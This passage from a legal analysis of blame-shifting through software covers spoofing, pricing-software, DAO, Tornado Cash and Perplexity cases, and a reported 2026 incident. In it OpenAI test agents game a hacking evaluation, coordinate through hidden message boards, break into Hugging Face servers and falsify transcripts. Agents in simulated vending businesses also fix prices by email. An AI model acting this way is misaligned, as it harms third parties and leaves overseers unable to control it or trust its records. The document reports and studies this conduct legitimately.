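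In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's claim that Workday was the employers' agent to proceed, because the employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates. She thought distinguishing between human and software decision-makers could gut the discrimination laws. In May 2025 she let him pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

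The alleged agent in Mobley is Workday, a company that can pay damages, which fits the conclusion of *Agents Aren't Agents*. The ruling also makes it harder for an employer to escape liability by handing control to a vendor, at least under statutes that expressly cover agents. The vendor becomes a defendant, and the employer remains liable for its own hiring.

### The cat's paw

American employment law offers a close analogy for a human who acts through a neutral decision-maker. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist. Two supervisors resented his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated its terms. The head of personnel, who did not share their hostility, relied on the report, reviewed Staub's file and fired him.

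In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intending to get an employee punished, and the act is a proximate cause of the punishment. The final decision-maker's independent judgment does not automatically break the chain of causation. Lawyers call this the cat's paw rule, after a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts from a fire and then takes them, leaving the cat with burnt paws.

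Suppose the exporter's manager wants to supply the listed buyer but never orders the sale. The manager marks the reseller as "cleared" in the customer database, and the agent, weighing price and delivery times, chooses that reseller. The agent makes the choice, but the manager corrupted the information behind it to get that result. Under Staub's reasoning, the company is liable in a civil case even though the agent weighed the options for itself. The criminal law doctrine of innocent agency leads to the same conclusion.

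The rule works less well when the machine supplies slanted information and a human makes the decision. For example, the exporter might require a compliance officer to approve every sale, and the agent might leave the reseller's delivery address out of its summary. The officer then approves the sale in good faith. In Staub, the court left open whether an employer is liable when one employee has the bad motive and another does the harmful act, and it noted that the Restatement points against combining the two. In this example neither has a bad motive, because the officer acted in good faith and the agent has no hostility or purpose that a court could attribute to the exporter. A claimant would have to argue that the officer was negligent to trust the summary, even though the officer may have had 200 summaries to approve that morning.

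## Trading programs, pricing software and blockchain organisations in court

Courts have already heard cases about forbidden acts that defendants carried out through software. In most of them, the program followed fixed rules that a human had written. The latest case, a dispute over a shopping assistant, involves an AI agent that works out its own steps.

### A trading program built to cancel its own orders

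Spoofing means placing an order on an exchange with the intention of cancelling it before anyone accepts it. Congress expressly banned it in 2010. A year later Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, had a programmer write software that traded in this way. Suppose a contract is selling for about $100. A spoofing program would work like this:

1. It offers to buy 10 contracts at $99.98.
2. It places orders to sell several hundred contracts just above the market price. Other traders see a flood of supply and lower their prices.
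3. Someone sells the program its 10 contracts at $99.98.
4. It cancels the large orders, then runs the same steps in reverse to sell the 10 contracts at a higher price.

Each round takes less than a second and earns very little. Coscia made about $1.4 million in ten weeks.

The offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the order, but Coscia's program placed the orders automatically. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence, finding his intent in the program's design. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the program cancelled the large orders if a certain time passed, the small orders were filled, or anyone accepted even one of the large orders. The court held that these settings together "clearly indicate an intent to cancel".

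Coscia argued that the ban was too vague, since traders lawfully cancel orders all the time. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* summarises the court's answer that a lawful trader cancels only if something happens after placing the order, whereas a spoofer never wants the order filled. Coscia's program also waited for something to happen before cancelling, which blurs the distinction. But its three conditions for cancelling covered almost every possible outcome, so a large order had hardly any chance of being filled.

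The trading results supported that reading. Coscia filled only 0.08% of his large orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. On another exchange, he made 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures. Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) also reports the programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump the market".

The software therefore made Coscia easier to convict. A trader who cancels a large order by hand can claim a change of mind, but Coscia had decided in advance when his orders would be cancelled, and the code recorded that decision.

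### The programmer who was not convicted

In February 2018 American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, who had written such a program. He was the founder of Edge Financial Technologies and faced one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*. His customer was Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had already pleaded guilty to spoofing.

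When several orders have the same price, exchanges usually fill the earliest first. Thakkar's program changed the size of Sarao's orders by one contract whenever another trader joined the queue. Each change sent the order to the back, where it was least likely to be filled.

Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) reports that the judge ended the conspiracy charge mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The remaining counts accused Thakkar of aiding and abetting, according to Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* (2019). The jury could not agree on those counts. Ten of the twelve jurors reportedly favoured acquittal, and the government chose not to try him again.

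Sarao had admitted his guilt, so there was a crime that Thakkar could have aided, but the prosecutors lacked proof that Thakkar shared Sarao's purpose. Coscia had specified his program himself, so its design was good evidence of what he wanted. Thakkar had built the program that Sarao ordered, so its design was better evidence against Sarao than against Thakkar.

The developer of a general-purpose AI agent is even less connected to any particular crime than Thakkar was. Thakkar wrote a function with an odd and specific effect, whereas the exporter's sales agent can sell to anybody.

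### Landlords who used the same pricing software

One person can commit spoofing, but price-fixing requires an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so two landlords who watch each other's advertisements and independently charge the same rent do not violate it.

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each of a landlord's apartments. Competing landlords supplied it with private data about their leases. The Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024. They alleged that landlords had shared the data knowing that their rivals were doing the same, and that the software used it to keep rents up. One landlord had said that using other subscribers' proprietary data was "classic price fixing".

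RealPage replied that the software only made recommendations, which landlords could reject and often did. The government pointed to a setting that accepted the recommendations automatically and to RealPage advisers who pressed landlords to follow them.

RealPage settled with the department in November 2025, so no court decided who was right. It paid no fine and admitted nothing, but it agreed to stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and to train its models on such data only when it is at least a year old. It also agreed to redesign features that limited price cuts or brought competitors' prices into line, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms apply to what the software does, so the monitor can check compliance without asking what any landlord intended.

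In a separate case brought by renters, a Tennessee judge let the claims about apartment buildings proceed in December 2023. But he declined to treat the arrangement as automatically unlawful, partly because landlords could depart from the recommendations. The renters therefore had to show that the arrangement harmed competition overall.

In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed one company's pricing software, holding that buying the same software from the same vendor did not by itself restrain trade. It was important that the guests who sued did not argue on appeal that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another. They also did not argue on appeal that the hotels had agreed with each other.

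This leaves a gap for AI agents. If the agents of two exporters each learn that high prices are profitable, and never communicate, there is probably no agreement to prosecute, even though customers pay cartel prices. The models that overcharged in the pricing experiment might fall into this gap. When agents do email each other to fix prices, as some of the simulated vending machine businesses did, the messages look like an agreement that no human made.

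### What a firm must know about its software or contractor

The European Union's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in two 2016 rulings. EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement.

The first ruling, *Eturas*, involved some 30 Lithuanian travel agencies that sold holidays through the same online booking system. In 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through the system's internal mail, saying it would cap discounts on online bookings at 3%. The administrator then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer larger discounts by taking extra steps. None of them replied to the message, and some said they had never read it.

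The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. A national court could presume knowledge if other evidence supported it, as long as the agency had a fair chance to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it had not opened the message. An agency that knew of the cap could be presumed to have joined the concerted practice unless it publicly distanced itself, complained to the authorities, or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts.

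Like the American test for willful blindness, *Eturas* thus gives firms some incentive to leave their messages unread. But once a firm knows what the software is doing, it cannot keep using it and defend itself by saying that someone else set the cap. If an exporter learned that its AI agent was fixing prices with a competitor's agent, the exporter's silence would count against it, even if it had never told its agent to collude.

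The second ruling, *VM Remonts*, involved a human intermediary. Three Latvian companies bid to supply food to schools and nurseries. One got help with its bid from a contractor, which passed the work to a subcontractor. The subcontractor's employee was also preparing the other two bids, and he used the first company's prices to calculate them, setting each about 5% below the one before. The first company said it had known nothing about this.

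A company normally answers for its employees' breaches of competition law, whether or not its managers know about them. The court held that a company that uses an independent contractor is liable only if at least one of three conditions applies:

1. The contractor was in fact working under the company's direction or control.
2. The company knew of the anticompetitive aims of its competitors and the contractor, and intended to contribute to them.
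3. The company could reasonably have foreseen the anticompetitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

If these conditions applied to AI agents, the first would cover an exporter that runs its own agent and can rewrite its instructions. An exporter that bought a sales service from a vendor might avoid the first but could still be liable under the third. A manager who knew that similar agents had formed cartels, and who demanded a target that could hardly be met at fair prices, would have trouble denying that the risk was foreseeable. As with the EU's ban on circumventing sanctions, much would depend on what counts as accepting a risk.

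### An organisation made of token holders

Some people have tried to give up all control of their software, usually by putting it on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, so that no single company can alter it.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, a company that ran software for betting on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company had not registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of futures trading. In August 2021 they transferred control of the software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO, whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens. One of the founders had told the community on a call that the advantage of the transfer was that the founders would be unable to act when regulators demanded compliance, because "we've given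 it all to the community".

This remark stated the purpose of the transfer in advance, which made the case unusually easy to understand as responsibility laundering. In September 2022 the CFTC announced a $250,000 settlement with the company and its founders, and sued the DAO.

The DAO had no office or officers to receive the lawsuit, so the CFTC posted the papers in the website's help chat and notified members on the DAO's discussion forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this. He found that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a category that also covers clubs with no formal legal structure. Nobody came forward to defend it, and in June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and close its website, and banned it from trading.

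Because the DAO did not appear, the judge ruled by default after hearing only the CFTC and some outside groups that had objected to his treatment of the DAO. The ruling is therefore a weaker precedent than a contested judgment, and it does not settle who has to pay. The CFTC treated everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, dissented because she saw no legal basis for making people liable just for voting. If voting creates liability, cautious token holders will stop voting, probably including those who might have voted to obey the law.

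### Code that nobody owned

Users of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which makes the payment hard to trace. The pools are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. In 2020 the developers went further than Ooki DAO by giving up the power to change the main pools, in a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers.

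OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, after finding that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that something is property only if someone can own it, and that nobody could own Tornado Cash's pools because nobody could alter them or keep anyone else out. Even OFAC could not stop North Korea from using them. The judges acknowledged that this left a gap in the law but said only Congress could fill it. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

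The ruling did not clear the service's developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He had argued that the pools ran by themselves. The court answered that the pools worked as the developers had designed them to, and that the developers had chosen not to include barriers against criminals. Pertsev appealed.

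Prosecutors in New York charged another developer, Roman Storm. They emphasised that the developers still ran parts of the service, such as the website most customers used, and made money from its digital token. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

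*Van Loon* was about whether the government could block the code, while the criminal cases were about what the developers had done before and after they gave up control of the pools. Making a program unstoppable may put it beyond the reach of a sanctions order, but releasing it is still an act of the person who released it.

### A shopping agent that Amazon refused to admit

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for its user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic. Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity in a letter of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser.

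Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet assistant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which prohibits unauthorised access to a computer. Perplexity argued that its customers had chosen to send the assistant. In March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. According to Search Engine Journal, she treated the customer's consent and Amazon's permission as separate requirements, so a shopper who gave Comet a password did not also give it Amazon's permission to use the account.

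The appeal judges found the case harder. According to a news report republished by Stockopedia, one compared the arrangement to a user handing Perplexity a key that it then used to enter Amazon's computers, and another asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order without answering that question. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court understood that the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for the next step, and that the browser on the user's computer carries them out. Because only the browser communicates with Amazon, the court held that the user accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant could not do so in its own right because "it is a tool, not a person" (opinion quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The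 judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

The court decided only that Perplexity was probably not the one entering the site. It did not hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service, so a shopper who sends in an unwelcome agent may be breaking a contract. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort, the law of civil wrongs.

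EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, called the ruling legally and technically correct. The ruling helps against an operator who blames an AI agent, because it treats the person who gave the instruction as the one who acted. It is less helpful against developers. Perplexity's servers determined the assistant's next step, but the company avoided liability at this stage largely because the step took place on someone else's computer. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit, which a developer can do without changing what its agent does.

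Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does for its users. A provider that does more than some undefined amount would become the legally relevant actor. On that view, Perplexity resembles RealPage more than Thakkar, because it keeps running a service instead of handing over a finished program.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider its ruling (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September, relying on contract law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. On 20 September, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI agent made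 by Meta, under its terms of use.

### Programs that follow rules and agents that choose

In these cases, defendants generally lost when a human had designed or adopted the software for a forbidden purpose, or kept running it and earning from it. Courts were more hesitant when they could not connect the defendant to that purpose, as with Thakkar, or when nobody could control the software, as with the Tornado Cash pools. AI agents are harder for their makers to predict than programs with fixed rules, but this does not determine whether anyone can stop them.

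| Software | Could its makers predict what it would do? | Could anyone change or stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia's trading program | Yes | Yes, Coscia |
| Ooki DAO's trading software | Yes | Yes, the token holders, by voting |
| The main Tornado Cash pools | Yes | No |
| The exporter's AI agent | Only roughly | Yes, the exporter |

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning therefore does not help the exporter. No one could control the pools because they could not be changed, whereas an ordinary AI agent may be easy to stop even if it surprises its operator every day.

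Coscia's conviction is harder to extend to AI agents. Suppose he had told an agent only to trade profitably, and the agent had discovered by itself that large orders move prices and that cancelling them costs nothing. The jury would have had no cancellation settings to read and no programmer to describe a decoy. The agent's logs might show a plan to cancel, but the agent would have made that plan itself. A court that looked at the programmer's state of mind, as the majority did in Quoine, would find nobody who had intended to spoof.

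The trading records would still exist. A trader who read in them that the agent had filled 0.08% of its large orders, and kept it running, would have adopted the method even without inventing it. From then on, the trader would be letting the agent place orders knowing that almost all of them were meant to be cancelled. A prosecutor could make a similar argument against the exporter's manager who set only a goal, using the sales reports the manager received after the first forbidden sale. The argument would not work for the first sale, or for any made before someone read the reports.

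## Harm that no human ordered

An AI agent may complete its first forbidden act before any human knows about it. In July 2026, several hundred agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Investigators have documented the incident in unusual detail, and American lawyers disagree about whether anyone can be liable for it.

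### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and had blocked almost all internet access. It had also reduced the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

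The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work to others.

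The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they thought the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flags, so they wanted to learn how the system worked. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for this reason, hoping to find records of other runs of the test there. About 700 agents took part. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

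METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact the report, and because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, describes a different motive, stealing an answer key. The access was unauthorised on either account.

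According to OpenAI's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The technical report also describes two earlier episodes. In May, OpenAI's agents communicated in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI investigated the outage, cleared the agents' message board, repaired the flaw and resumed training. It believed it had fixed the problem, but two days later the agents had a new message board.

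Other developers soon reported break-ins. Anthropic reviewed its test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a configuration error that had left test environments connected to the internet. Meta disclosed a similar incident, and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, found that the incidents had different causes, and cautions against treating them as one phenomenon. The incidents in all three disclosures occurred in tests, not in ordinary commercial use.

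### Intentional access

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity. Its main offences treat getting into a computer separately from the harm that follows.

| Provision | What the defendant must do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The defendant obtains information |
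| Section 1030(a)(4) | Knowingly access it without authorisation, intending to defraud | The defendant furthers the fraud and obtains something of value |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmit code or commands | Damage that the defendant intended |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access it without authorisation | Damage that the defendant caused recklessly |

A prosecutor could probably prove the conduct. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as a tool of the person using it, and by that reasoning OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's servers through its agents. The obstacle is intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, according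 to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help, since hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

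Cohen and colleagues are more optimistic about the provision on reckless damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards and set it to hack while it had even a restricted route to the internet. But the provision still requires the access itself to be intentional, as the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out.

The two precedents in the Ballard Spahr alert do not solve this problem, because both defendants intended their code to reach the computers it affected, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside the test. In United States v. Morris (1991), the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. He had meant the program to enter them, but not to damage them. In Bowen v. Porsche (2021), a court let a claim proceed against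 a carmaker that had intentionally sent out a software update, which allegedly damaged a customer's car.

### If the agents had been employees

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

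An employee who wrote that a break-in was unethical and then joined it would be easy to convict. Convicting OpenAI would be harder, because a company is generally guilty of an employee's federal crime only if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. Hilton's purchasing agent disobeyed his manager, but he was still doing the hotel's business. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on OpenAI's own test, and an employee who did that would be deceiving the company.

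The thought experiment also adds a human who intended the access, which the real case lacks. Ohm recognises this difficulty. He testified that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He pointed instead to state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices, and encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable. His position is therefore closer to Bailey's than it first appears.

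### Does repetition amount to knowledge?

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it. After several incidents, he considers another one "at a minimum knowing".

His argument has become stronger since he made it, because OpenAI has told Californian investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. However, knowing that something may happen again is different from intending it. A delivery company with a thousand vans knows that one of its drivers will probably injure somebody this year, but it does not intend the injury.

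Like the exporter with 200 sales, a developer that runs thousands of tests a year may be nearly sure that one will end in a break-in without expecting it of any particular test. A court that looked at the whole year might find that the developer was practically certain of a break-in, which criminal law sometimes treats as knowledge or even intention. But a prosecutor would normally have to charge access to a particular victim's computers, and the developer would not have known beforehand who the victim would be.

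A company's beliefs after an incident also matter. OpenAI resumed training in July because it thought its repair had worked. A company that honestly believes this does not know that the next run will escape, though it may have been careless to trust the repair. Each failed repair makes such a belief less credible.

Ryan Calo of the University of Washington also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. That is closer to the usual definition of knowledge. Recklessness ordinarily means awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and under that definition Kajunju has a good argument against a developer that keeps running the same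 tests in the same environment. But the hacking statute requires more than recklessness about access.

His rule could also discourage companies from investigating. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. If each discovery made the next break-in count as knowing, a developer that never searched would be safer from prosecution than one that did. The test for willful blindness has the same weakness.

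Kajunju is clearly right in one situation. If a developer's staff see an agent inside somebody else's computer and let it continue, they know about that particular access. The company would then struggle to defend itself against a charge covering everything the agent did from that moment.

### How an accident can turn into laundering

On the known facts, the Hugging Face break-in was not responsibility laundering, because OpenAI did not put its agents between itself and an act it wanted done. It had no apparent use for Hugging Face's data, and the cheating made its test results less reliable. The break-in resembles the unforeseen case, in which the exporter's agent bypassed working safeguards.

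The resemblance is imperfect because OpenAI had asked its agents to practise hacking and had reduced their safeguards. The exporter would be in a similar position if it had used a list of invented customers to train its sales agent to evade buyer screening, and the agent had then applied the same methods to real customers. The manager would not have wanted the forbidden sale but could not reasonably call it a complete surprise.

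The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. A company that missed the signs may have been negligent, while one that saw them and chose not to follow up is closer to the manager who switched off the logs.

An accident turns into laundering when a firm starts to rely on it. For example, a market research company might find that its agent sometimes breaks into competitors' databases when it lacks information. The company apologises after the first break-in but keeps the data. It then sets the agent harder questions, leaves its access unchanged and does not ask where the answers come from. After the fifth break-in, it says again that the agent acted alone. No single instruction was unlawful, but the company is now using behaviour it knows about to obtain data it could not lawfully take itself.

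An investigator could look at what the company did between incidents. A firm that deletes the stolen data, informs the victim and restricts the agent is treating the break-in as a failure. Keeping the data and raising the agent's performance target suggests the firm wanted it to happen again. The same test would work for an exporter that finds a forbidden sale in its agent's logs and lets the agent carry on unchanged because revenue is up.

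A company can also launder blame for an accident after it happens. On Rubel and colleagues' account, it would do so by blaming everything on a "rogue" AI, which would hide the company's own decisions about safeguards and monitoring. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, he rejected the idea that people could "pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI's conduct is harder to classify than that remark implies, because it published a technical report and gave METR more than a thousand transcripts, but the complaint accuses it of withholding details of other incidents from the state.

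### Suing over a foreseeable attack

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an AI agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is persuasive for criminal liability, because the hacking statute requires intent and nobody at OpenAI seems to have had it. It would go too far for civil liability, where a victim claiming negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that foreseeability becomes easier to argue as incidents become more frequent, so Kajunju's point about repetition is much more useful in a civil court than in a criminal one.

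Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked (Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The comparison implies stricter liability than he seems to intend, because at common law the keeper of a tiger is usually liable for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked. If the law treated AI models the same way, a developer's precautions would not protect it from paying damages.

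Hugging Face has chosen not to sue, but on 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is asking for an order against further intrusions but no damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The California law also refers to knowing access, so the group may face the same difficulty as a federal prosecutor.

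The state's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, largely avoids this difficulty because the state has to prove what OpenAI itself did, said and could have expected, but not that anyone intended the break-in. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and robust monitoring.

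The July outage is probably the state's best evidence, since OpenAI's agents had compromised one of its systems days before the attack. General warnings that AI could help hackers are weaker evidence, because OpenAI could have foreseen that danger without foreseeing that hundreds of isolated agents would organise themselves.

OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That claim may help OpenAI show that reasonable care does not always prevent such incidents, but it also makes them look more foreseeable. A court can also find that an industry's usual precautions fall short of reasonable care. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), the Second Circuit held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even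 though most other tugs had none either.

OpenAI's financial risk depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the total could be far higher if it counted every customer who received a misleading assurance. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. It is also seeking binding orders to end the practices, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties.

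### Federal enforcement policy

The federal government has promised tougher enforcement without changing what prosecutors must prove. On 2 June, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. In Section 4, he directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking statute against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". He specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

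Cohen and colleagues believe that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The president's order may make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. The order also describes someone who uses AI as a means of breaking in, which fits a case where a human directs an AI to break in but is a poor fit for the Hugging Face break-in.

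The Ballard Spahr lawyers advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered, and who approved it. Such a record can help a careful company answer a charge of recklessness, but it can also prove that a careless one knew about the risk.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build. The administration has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". However, Bailey and Weil have identified a serious gap in existing law, which weakens any policy that relies on it. Some senators have since proposed legislation to fill the gap.

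### Deterring the agent instead of blaming someone

Just Security observes that AI can cause harm for which no individual is clearly to blame, even when all the facts are known. In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) use the title term for conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, but for which nobody, human or artificial, can legitimately be punished. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it.

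When an AI agent causes harm that no human ordered, Nerantzi and Sartor propose to stop looking for blame and concentrate on deterrence, in a system separate from criminal law. Economists have long modelled a criminal as someone who compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment. Nerantzi and Sartor argue that an AI agent may fit this model better than people do. Although it cannot deserve punishment, it can take sanctions into account and avoid acts where the expected sanction outweighs the gain.

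Suppose an agent gains 10 points for passing a test by cheating and loses 50 if the scorer catches it. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss is 15 points, so cheating lowers the agent's expected score. If the agent can alter its own records and reduce that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 5 points and cheating raises its expected score.

METR found that at least 20% of the OpenAI agents it studied were interested in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying some entries, mostly as small tests. They expected the scorer to disqualify them, and they responded to that penalty by trying to hide the evidence. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. Such an agent is not simply maximising its own score, so a penalty on that score may not deter it.

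The idea is still useful for developers, who can penalise forbidden acts during training and keep the records where agents cannot reach them. It is less useful against laundering, because a manager who profits from forbidden sales has no reason to choose an agent that avoids them and would probably prefer one trained with weaker penalties. Deterring agents therefore depends on giving the people who build and use them a reason to install the deterrent.

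## Laws that bar the defence that the AI acted alone

Legislators can give people a reason to control their AI agents by stopping them from blaming the agents in court. California and Utah have done so, and members of Congress proposed broader laws in autumn 2026. Some of these measures only remove this defence, while others would make a company liable even if it had been careful.

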